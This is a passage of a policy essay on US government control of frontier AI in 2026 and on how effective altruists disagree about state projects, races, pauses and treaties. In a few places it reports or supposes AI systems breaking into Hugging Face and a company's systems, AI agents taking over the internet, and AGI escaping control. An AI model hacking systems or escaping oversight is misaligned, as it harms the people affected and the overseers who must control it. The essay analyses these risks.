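The government also tightened its control over computing power. In November, the Commerce Department's export control bureau announced a rule on foreign access to "super intelligence" chips, though the bureau says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres in countries such as Malaysia, which gave them the computing power without the chips entering China.

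Since 19 November, data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China have needed a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exports of the chips to Malaysia and four other countries also need one, though many American-owned buyers are exempt. A year earlier, the USCC had recommended almost the opposite for chips near the limit of what America would export. It wanted rentals to replace sales, because a provider can check what a customer is doing and cut off access.

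These rules let the government decide who may use American chips. This gives it considerable power over the industry, but no say in what American laboratories build with the chips.

The government's intervention at Nvidia was more unusual. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left in November, and the board at first ruled out his return. It reinstated him after 11 days and said it had "received input from senior levels of the United States government", according to *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026). Trump later said he had felt very strongly that Huang should come back. By contrast, the government agreed not to take a board seat when it bought a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, so it may have had more influence over Nvidia than its shares give it over Intel.

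### Three bills in Congress

Congress has been slower to act than the president. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, with a section on governing frontier AI. The draft would also have temporarily overridden some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

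By 4 December, members had put forward three stronger proposals, which Transformer (December 2026) compares in *The strongest AI bills yet*. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in when the government could step in:

- **Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards. The government could block a model it found dangerous, but the bill would not tell developers in advance what precautions to take.
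- **Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company released an advanced model. If the regulator had not made up its mind, the company would have to wait.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

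A company could build a system that can do AI research and use it only in its own laboratory to design a successor, which is how Aschenbrenner's intelligence explosion would begin. A rule about releases might never apply, because the company wouldn't have released anything. Of the three proposals, the SAFE AI Act seems best suited to this case, since its evaluators would already be in the building and the government could order the company to slow down.

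It would also come late. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they wouldn't begin until mid-2028. Many people who expect AGI soon think AI could be doing most AI research by then.

None of the bills would merge the laboratories or pay for an AGI programme. The commission wanted to help America win, but members of Congress who take the danger seriously have so far mostly considered how to restrain the companies.

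### Calls to take the companies over

Some on the American left want the government to go much further. The journalist Spencer Ackerman argues for seizing the AI companies without compensation in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026). He thinks a handful of untrustworthy rich men control something like a weapon of mass destruction, that they expect it to wipe out office jobs, and that they have inflated a financial bubble that threatens the economy. He cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Ackerman thinks the public should not leave the technology in the hands of people who believe that. His reasons have little to do with China.

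Ackerman also attacks a bill Anthropic has drafted, under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. He reads this as permission to harm up to 50 people. That reading is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model does not make smaller harms legal. But he has a point that a company with a commercial interest in the threshold should not choose it.

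Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act. The Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026, after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Directing industry under that act is much less drastic than confiscating a company. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Ackerman's plan would therefore probably need a new law and a lot of money.

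A deeper problem is who would control AI after a government seizure. Ackerman objects that AI is becoming embedded in the security state, but a seizure under a defence law would give control of it to the president and the agencies Ackerman distrusts. Aschenbrenner's project has the same problem.

Sacks opposes a larger role for the state. In November 2025, while he was still Trump's adviser, he ruled out a federal bailout for AI companies. He said the United States had at least five major developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. A bailout is one of the more likely routes to public ownership because governments often take shares in the companies they rescue, as the United States did with General Motors in 2009. Sacks has also said that he worries less about runaway machines than about an Orwellian future in which governments use AI to control what people know, and a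 nationalised laboratory would make such control easier.

His point about competition is a good argument against rescuing a single failing company. It is weaker if one developer gets far ahead, because then no other company could take its place.

### From funding to ownership

Most US measures from 2025 and 2026 fall in the middle of the range between the government paying for AI and owning it. The table orders them by how much control they give the government.

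| Degree of control | In force or already used | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Funding and contracts | Genesis Mission; Pentagon contracts with AI companies | The USCC's 2024 programme, as Kuiken explained it |
| Requests and early access | June order; limited release of GPT-5.6 | |
| Power to block | Withdrawal of two Anthropic models; November chip rule | FRONTIER Act; MONITOR Act |
| Direction of the work | | SAFE AI Act, through limits on the pace of progress |
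| Ownership | A minority stake in Intel, but no frontier laboratory | Ackerman's confiscation |

The government has gained the power to say no to companies, but not much power to tell them what to build. It is also a small customer. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The combined maximum of $800 million is less than a thousandth of the $895 billion that Anthropic alone has committed to spend.

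### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Most of Aschenbrenner's dated predictions about the government have more than two years left to run.

| What he predicted | When | Record to 5 December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations push the government into sudden action | No firm date | Mythos led to the June order, and the withdrawal followed ten days later | Partly held |
| Washington seriously asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | 2026–27 | The USCC asked in 2024 and then moved on; Congress is discussing regulators | Not yet due, with little sign of it |
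| A government AGI project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | No public project | Not yet due |
| The leading laboratories merge | Late 2026 to 2028 | They still compete | Not yet due |
| Congress appropriates trillions | Late 2026 to 2028 | Private investors still supply most of the money | Not yet due |
| Democracies form a coalition to build superintelligence | Late 2026 to 2028 | No such coalition | Not yet due |

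None of his predictions about the government has strictly failed. On the loosest reading, which counts defence contracts as a project, the forecast came true in July 2025, well before the date he gave, though the contracts hardly changed who controlled AI. On the bolder reading, the government has about 25 months left to fulfil the forecast and has not visibly begun.

The government could still change course as suddenly as it did over Covid, but that would probably take a much greater shock than Mythos. Officials responded to Mythos by delaying its use and testing similar models, which they could do without nationalising the companies. Aschenbrenner was right that the government would intervene once AI became dangerous enough to frighten it, but he expected it to build superintelligence itself, and so far it has only wanted a veto.

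## Where effective altruists disagree

Effective altruists disagree about whether the US government should go beyond a veto and build AGI itself. People in or near the movement have variously argued for a state project, a lead held by careful companies, several competing developers, an international project, or a treaty that stops everyone. Some prominent people in this debate don't call themselves effective altruists, and one Effective Altruism Forum user has dropped the label because of the debate.

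### How the Forum received the 2024 proposal

The few Forum readers who discussed the USCC's recommendation in November 2024 mostly took it badly. "I spent all day crying about this," one wrote, adding that effective altruists had contributed to the recommendation, because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. A later comment in the same thread attributed part of Aschenbrenner's influence to EA ideas and to mentoring by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the EA funder Open Philanthropy. Aschenbrenner did work for the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker run by effective altruists, before he joined OpenAI.

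Another reader felt no such guilt, replying that nobody in the movement had made Aschenbrenner write his chapter on beating China and that most effective altruists opposed anything that might start a war between great powers. The reader compared blaming all of them to blaming the physicists of the 1930s for the atomic bomb. A few of those physicists did ask for the bomb, but the comparison seems fair to the movement as a whole.

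Other readers were more detached. One was reminded of the missile gap and linked to Belfield's essay about it. Another asked how often Congress had followed the commission's top recommendation, which it has not done in this case.

In a separate thread, a reader argued that the US government should pursue AGI as soon as it recognises that AGI is possible, because doing so would be the best use of the country's resources and could bring enormous growth and a decisive advantage over rivals. However, the reader was "setting aside AI risk concerns", which are the main reason most effective altruists care about AGI. The reader also doubted that China was racing.

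A later Forum post, *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, led to something closer to a count. The poster complained that most of EA, or at least most of its money and power, wanted to race to superintelligence "safely", and no longer identified as an effective altruist for that reason. Someone replied with a poll of 39 Forum users. Its percentages work out as follows:

| What respondents wanted | Votes |
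|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 5 |
| Pause AI now in some form | 10 |
| Pause if a particular event or threshold occurs | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 12 |
| Neutral | 2 |
| Speed up AI in a safe American laboratory | 2 |

Of the 39 people polled, 23 wanted AI to stop or pause, now or under some condition, and only two wanted to speed it up. The original poster was not persuaded, because the respondents included no large donors and nobody from Open Philanthropy or 80,000 Hours. The poster also thought that investments in Anthropic had corrupted the people with influence. A poll of 39 volunteers can't settle this, but the result and the poster's criticism could both be right, since most ordinary members may want a pause while the movement's money and most influential people support a company that is racing.

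### Aschenbrenner, Forethought and Belfield

Aschenbrenner is the best-known supporter of a state-led project. His main premise is that a lead in superintelligence would be decisive and that only a state could protect it. He has to answer Futerman's objection that officials who merged the laboratories to beat China would not then agree to slow down.

The Forethought researchers prefer several projects with better safeguards, mainly because a single project would concentrate too much power. But those safeguards depend on Congress, which has not yet passed any.

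Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also doesn't want safety to depend on one laboratory's lead. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he favours open access to models, defences spread across society, cryptographic checks and international oversight. Open access would make it harder for anyone to monopolise AI, but it would also give attackers the models. The hacking ability of Zhipu's open-weight model shows that this problem is already serious.

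Belfield, who warned effective altruists against imagining a race, also proposed in 2025 that a US-led partnership of allied states and companies carry out the largest training runs. He assumes that countries will accept limits on AI more readily if they share both its benefits and control over it. William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, and Rose Hadshar of Forethought have suggested Intelsat as a precedent. The United States and its partners set it up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States initially held a 61% share, so it could lead while its partners shared the costs and profits.

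The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and founded its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. That did little harm, because two satellite networks can coexist. But if ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, an allied project without China would still be a race. Including China would require the United States to share its most powerful technology with the rival it fears most.

### Amodei's "entente"

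Dario Amodei wants careful companies in democratic countries to hold the lead in AI. In *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, a hostile critic of EA, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and Amodei one of the first effective altruists, though these are not Amodei's own labels.

Amodei described the strategy, which he calls an "entente", in an October 2024 essay. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the same offer.

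This is close to the deal Aschenbrenner wants to offer China, and both men cite the sharing of civilian nuclear technology as a precedent. But Aschenbrenner expects the state to take charge of building the AI, whereas Amodei, who runs one of the AI companies, wants the companies to keep building it under stronger rules. In January 2026, according to The Decoder's summary, Amodei added that democracies should use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

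Amodei's main premise is that the danger depends on how people build AI. He therefore thinks a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer, which he calls a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

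Amodei wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He now wanted AI to advance more slowly because it was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar group of AI agents could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

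Amodei proposed independent evaluators inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei still wants export controls to keep China behind, and he still rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

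So he now wants to slow the race down without giving up the American lead. China would have to accept limits on AI while the United States withheld the chips China needs to catch up. A Chinese leader might reasonably see this as a request to stay behind for good.

### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist, chairs the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on dangers from advanced technology. He writes as a member of the AI safety community, which only partly overlaps with EA. He attacked the entente in *The Hopium Wars* in October 2024, a month before the commission made its recommendation.

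Tegmark distinguishes an arms race, in which the winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line. He thinks the entente would lead to a suicide race. If the West races, he argues, China almost certainly will too, and both will then cut corners on safety. He expects one of them to build AGI before anyone knows how to control it, because controlling it is proving harder than building it.

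He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company can't plausibly say it has a plan but must hide it from competitors, because if it lost the race, it would much rather its rivals controlled their AGI than have that AGI take over. The argument is clever, but it only applies to methods of control. A company might still hide a safety method if publishing it would also help competitors make their models more capable.

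Tegmark's alternative is "tool AI", AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, such as finding medicines or preventing car crashes. Each country would set national safety standards, as it does for drugs and aircraft, and let companies build any AI tool that met them. AGI would have to wait until its developers could show, with numbers, that it was safe enough. Regulators already require this for jet engines, whose failure rate must be below 0.0001% an hour.

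Tegmark thinks no treaty would be needed at first, because the United States and China would each adopt such standards out of self-interest and then have good reason to press other countries to do the same. In terms of the payoff models, he thinks losing control would be so likely and so harmful that each country should hold back regardless of what the other does.

But a government has to believe this before acting on it, and tools are getting harder to tell apart from AGI. The same general-purpose model can write a company's software, search for drugs and help design its successor. A regulator would have to decide which of these uses made the model AGI rather than a tool.

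Tegmark responded to the commission the day after its report came out. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called an AGI race a suicide race and the proposed project a threat to American national security. He expected AGI to improve and copy itself at terrifying speed, and thought everyone in a race would have reasons to let it make more decisions.

Tegmark also accused the commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI was almost certainly controllable. This goes too far, since the commission hardly discussed AGI and seems to have ignored the problem of control rather than misrepresented it. He overstated the agreement among experts too. He cited a 2023 statement by leading researchers and company heads, but they agreed only that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, not that AGI would be uncontrollable. Several of them run companies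 that are trying to build AGI.

One reader of *The Hopium Wars* thought the real disagreement was over whether loss of control or permanent authoritarian rule was more likely. The reader guessed Amodei puts the chance of permanent authoritarianism at 50–75% if nobody intervenes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a democratic race to AGI would halve the chance of permanent authoritarian rule but raise the chance of losing control from 10% to 25%, and that the two outcomes are equally bad and can't both happen. Someone who starts with a 60% chance of authoritarian rule should support the race, because it cuts the total chance of disaster from 70% to 55%. For someone who starts at 20%, the race raises the total from 30% to 35%.

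### A halt by treaty

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants an international ban on building superintelligence. MIRI was founded in 2000, before EA, though EA donors have helped fund it. His main premise is that anyone who builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods will lose control of it. The main problem with a ban is verifying compliance, which MIRI researchers' 2025 draft treaty did not fully solve.

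An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argues for a halt on grounds that don't depend on AI being uncontrollable. It presents Americans with a scenario in which China's latest public models are about six months ahead of America's, informants report that far stronger ones are nearly ready, and China refuses to talk. In the scenario, Congress concludes that the United States can still win a war now but won't be able to once China has superintelligence, so it demands that China stop and threatens a nuclear strike if China refuses. Chinese leaders could reason the same way about an American project, so even a perfectly safe and obedient American superintelligence could lead to nuclear war.

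Reversing the roles is a good way to show Americans how their project might look from abroad. But the essay treats the attack as practically certain, whereas Rendall and colleagues give several reasons why China might hold back. The proposed global moratorium would probably also need the threat of nuclear force behind it. But if it began early, it would give governments several years to set up inspections and correct false alarms. If the United States made credible commitments first, China would have less reason to fear an American project, though it might also see a chance to get ahead.

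### Building AI in order to make it safe

Supporters and critics of Amodei's strategy argued about it for much of autumn 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic. According to Fortune, he said both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and longtime supporter of effective altruism, then argued against pressing everyone at these companies to do what Coxon did, an approach he called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". He wanted to keep open what he called Plan C, in which the more careful companies get ahead, use their lead to make their AI safer, and release it just before less careful competitors catch up. Aschenbrenner's plan uses a lead in the same way, but the state holds it instead of companies.

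Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that Alexander still supports a global pause, so the practical disagreement is smaller than it looks. But Mowshowitz thinks that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, and that people who resign and raise the alarm do have an effect.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that Plan C is nearly the same as the openly nationalistic plan to dominate everyone else. In both, he writes, people who think of themselves as the good guys build dangerous AI quickly so that the bad guys don't get there first. The plans differ in what the winner intends to do afterwards, but nobody in Beijing or at a rival company can check Anthropic's intentions, so rivals have much the same reason to hurry in either case.

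Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), a company stops its frontier training and moves the staff to safety research and products, then resumes training if its competitors don't follow. The company would lose some time but not its place in the industry, which answers the usual objection that a pause hands the lead to someone worse. The company would still have to decide how long to wait and judge whether a rival that had announced a pause was really pausing.

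Plan C requires a lead long enough to use for safety work. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), a LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous CA23, estimates that Anthropic's lead will probably be less than a month. CA23 credits the company with some achievements, such as improving its competitors' safety practices, and accepts that its strategy might be the best available if the risk of misaligned AI were negligible. In that case, however, there would be little need to use the lead for safety work.

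Amodei has offered a small delay without waiting for his competitors. Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who sides with those who want the companies to stop, calculates the total delay in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). If it takes six more generations of models to reach a point where people can no longer stop the AI, the wait adds 6 × 14 = 84 days.

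Amodei would like the law to require 60 to 90 days at first. On Häggström's assumption, that would add 360 to 540 days, roughly the extra year or more that Amodei thinks could make a big difference. So Amodei's own reasoning supports the longer wait, but he won't adopt it unless his competitors have to as well. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay.

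### The November statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, an open letter saying that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first. They also say the company uses its reputation for safety to win over investors and employees, has quietly weakened its safety pledges, and has lobbied for regulation that suits it.

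Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that the letter had more than 1,000 signatories within a week. They include Soares and Tegmark, but also Torres, who considers EA a dangerous cult, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the effective accelerationist movement. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) quotes Hendrycks, the centre's director, as saying that the signatories disagree on almost everything but all see the danger in a company that thinks its own dominance is for the greater good. The signatures are therefore better evidence of distrust of Anthropic than of support for a halt.

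The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives more detailed evidence. Anthropic told investors in its stock market filing that Claude writes over 90% of its own code. In February it dropped its promises to pause unsafe development, and in 2024 it would not support a California safety bill until legislators had removed some of the bill's main provisions. The charge of racing seems well founded. The description of the February change as quiet is harder to support, since CNN reported on it at the time.

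Amodei had answered many of the same charges about three weeks earlier, in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and the comment "you can't do safety from second place". Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei said the deals were ordinary business, Anthropic had needed more flexibility in its safety policy, and it could have handled some of the other matters better.

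Amodei then gave his own list of choices that had cost the company money. Anthropic had supported a California AI safety law, delayed the release of Mythos, refused to sell to Chinese companies and clashed with the Pentagon. Mowshowitz agrees that these were costly, but thinks Anthropic had little choice in several cases.

These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say about safety. But most of the critics' case is about the strategy's effects on everyone else, and a sincere company can speed up a race as much as a cynical one. Soares takes a more cautious position than the letter he signed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he writes that he has no confident view on whether it is right to build superintelligence because others would do it less safely. He is confident that anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the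 circumstances that seem to make it necessary.

### The beliefs behind the positions

Five beliefs account for most of the disagreement. Individual supporters vary, but the positions roughly depend on the following:

| Position | When AGI will arrive | Difficulty of alignment | Trust in the US government | China's aims | Influence in national security circles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-led project (Aschenbrenner) | Very soon | Solvable with a lead | More than in companies | To win, by theft if necessary | Essential |
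| Careful companies and democracies (Amodei) | Soon | Solvable if development slows | Enough to regulate, with limits on military use | Dangerous if it wins, but open to some cooperation | Worth having, within limits |
| Several projects (Forethought) | Possibly soon | Serious, but takeover unlikely | Too little to give it sole control | Would speed up if the West merged its projects | Useful for better safeguards |
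| International project (Belfield) | Soon enough to prepare now | Hard enough to need common rules | More if allies share control | Uncertain, so check before racing | Useful, but experts shouldn't call for a race |
| Halt by treaty (Soares) | Uncertain, perhaps soon | Far from solved | Enough to negotiate and enforce a treaty | To survive, like everyone else | Useful if it leads to a treaty |

Timelines explain less of the disagreement than one might expect, since people who expect AGI within a few years hold all of these positions. Tegmark says the date doesn't matter to his argument, as long as AGI arrives before anyone can control it. The difficulty of alignment matters much more. A short lead is valuable if a few months of work with a powerful model would be enough to make it safe, but no plausible lead is long enough if that work would take decades.

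The disagreement over how far to trust the government is mainly among people who agree that someone should build AGI. Aschenbrenner and the Forethought researchers both take competition with China seriously. He fears the head of a company with superintelligence more than he fears a president, while they fear a single project under either. Beliefs about China matter most to the case for a treaty, because China's government may sign one if it wants to survive, but may sign and then cheat if it wants to dominate.

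The last column is about tactics as much as beliefs. Officials listened to Aschenbrenner partly because he wrote about beating China, and someone who wants to advise them on safety may have to use similar language to be heard. That could be worthwhile if the adviser then writes rules on inspections or prevents a reckless project, but the adviser may also help convince officials that they are in a race. One Forum reader saw a gap between most effective altruists and a few influential ones in Washington, as one would expect if people who don't adopt the language of national security lose their influence.

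AI companies face the same choice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but reversed course between 2024 and 2026 and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic's refusal of some Pentagon requests shows that a company can work with the military without agreeing to everything, though the threat that followed shows that refusing is risky. Influence in Washington has not protected the effective altruism movement either. *Effective Altruism, AI, and Heresy* (Johnson, 2026) mentions that President Trump criticised effective altruists by name in September 2026.

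### Critics who think AGI gets too much attention

Many critics outside EA think all five positions answer the wrong question. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes the promise of AGI as "tilting the scales" in debates about what AI is already doing to society. If AGI will soon cure diseases and decide the balance of power, complaints about working conditions or data centres' water use can look petty. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* compares talk of AGI in security debates to religious prophecy about the end of the world.

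Faine Greenwood, who writes about drones, makes the point with satire in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026). Greenwood imagines that governments had ignored the risk of drones hitting passenger jets and had instead paid bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and fly drones into people. The satire works less well now that AI models have actually broken into a company's systems.

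AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group that studies how automated systems affect people, makes a more careful argument. It accepts that AI poses long-term risks. But its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), objects that people treat AGI as inevitable and ask only how to live with it, when whether to build it is a political choice. This is a good criticism of Aschenbrenner, who argues that the government project is coming anyway, and of company leaders who say they can't stop. It doesn't apply to Soares, whose case is that governments can choose not to build superintelligence.

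Loi and colleagues also object to the arithmetic behind longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. Multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by a nearly infinite number of future people gives a result that outweighs any present harm. The 1% is also a personal judgement, because nobody can observe how often AGI causes extinction. Loi and colleagues add that human rights violations could weaken democracy, which could leave countries unable to cooperate against a real threat to humanity. They suggest that longtermists give such indirect dangers less attention because these are harder to model.

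The case for worrying about AGI doesn't depend on concern for future generations, however. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone in the next decade, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would be about 80 million. Loi and colleagues could fairly reply that the 1% is a guess, but a government that ignores the danger is also guessing when it treats the chance as close to zero.

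They also think companies like to talk about extinction because it doesn't threaten their profits. That may have been true when the talk led only to research grants, but it is harder to believe after OpenAI's costly pauses in 2026. A treaty against superintelligence would also take away much of what investors are paying for.

The evidence that attention to AGI crowds out other problems is also thin. Loi and colleagues cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, but that money might not otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or election misinformation. Crowding out seems more likely with legislators' time, which is scarcer. Even so, some measures would help with both AGI risks and other harms. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule, for example, would cover a model that harmed one person through an unintended action as well as one that caused a catastrophe.
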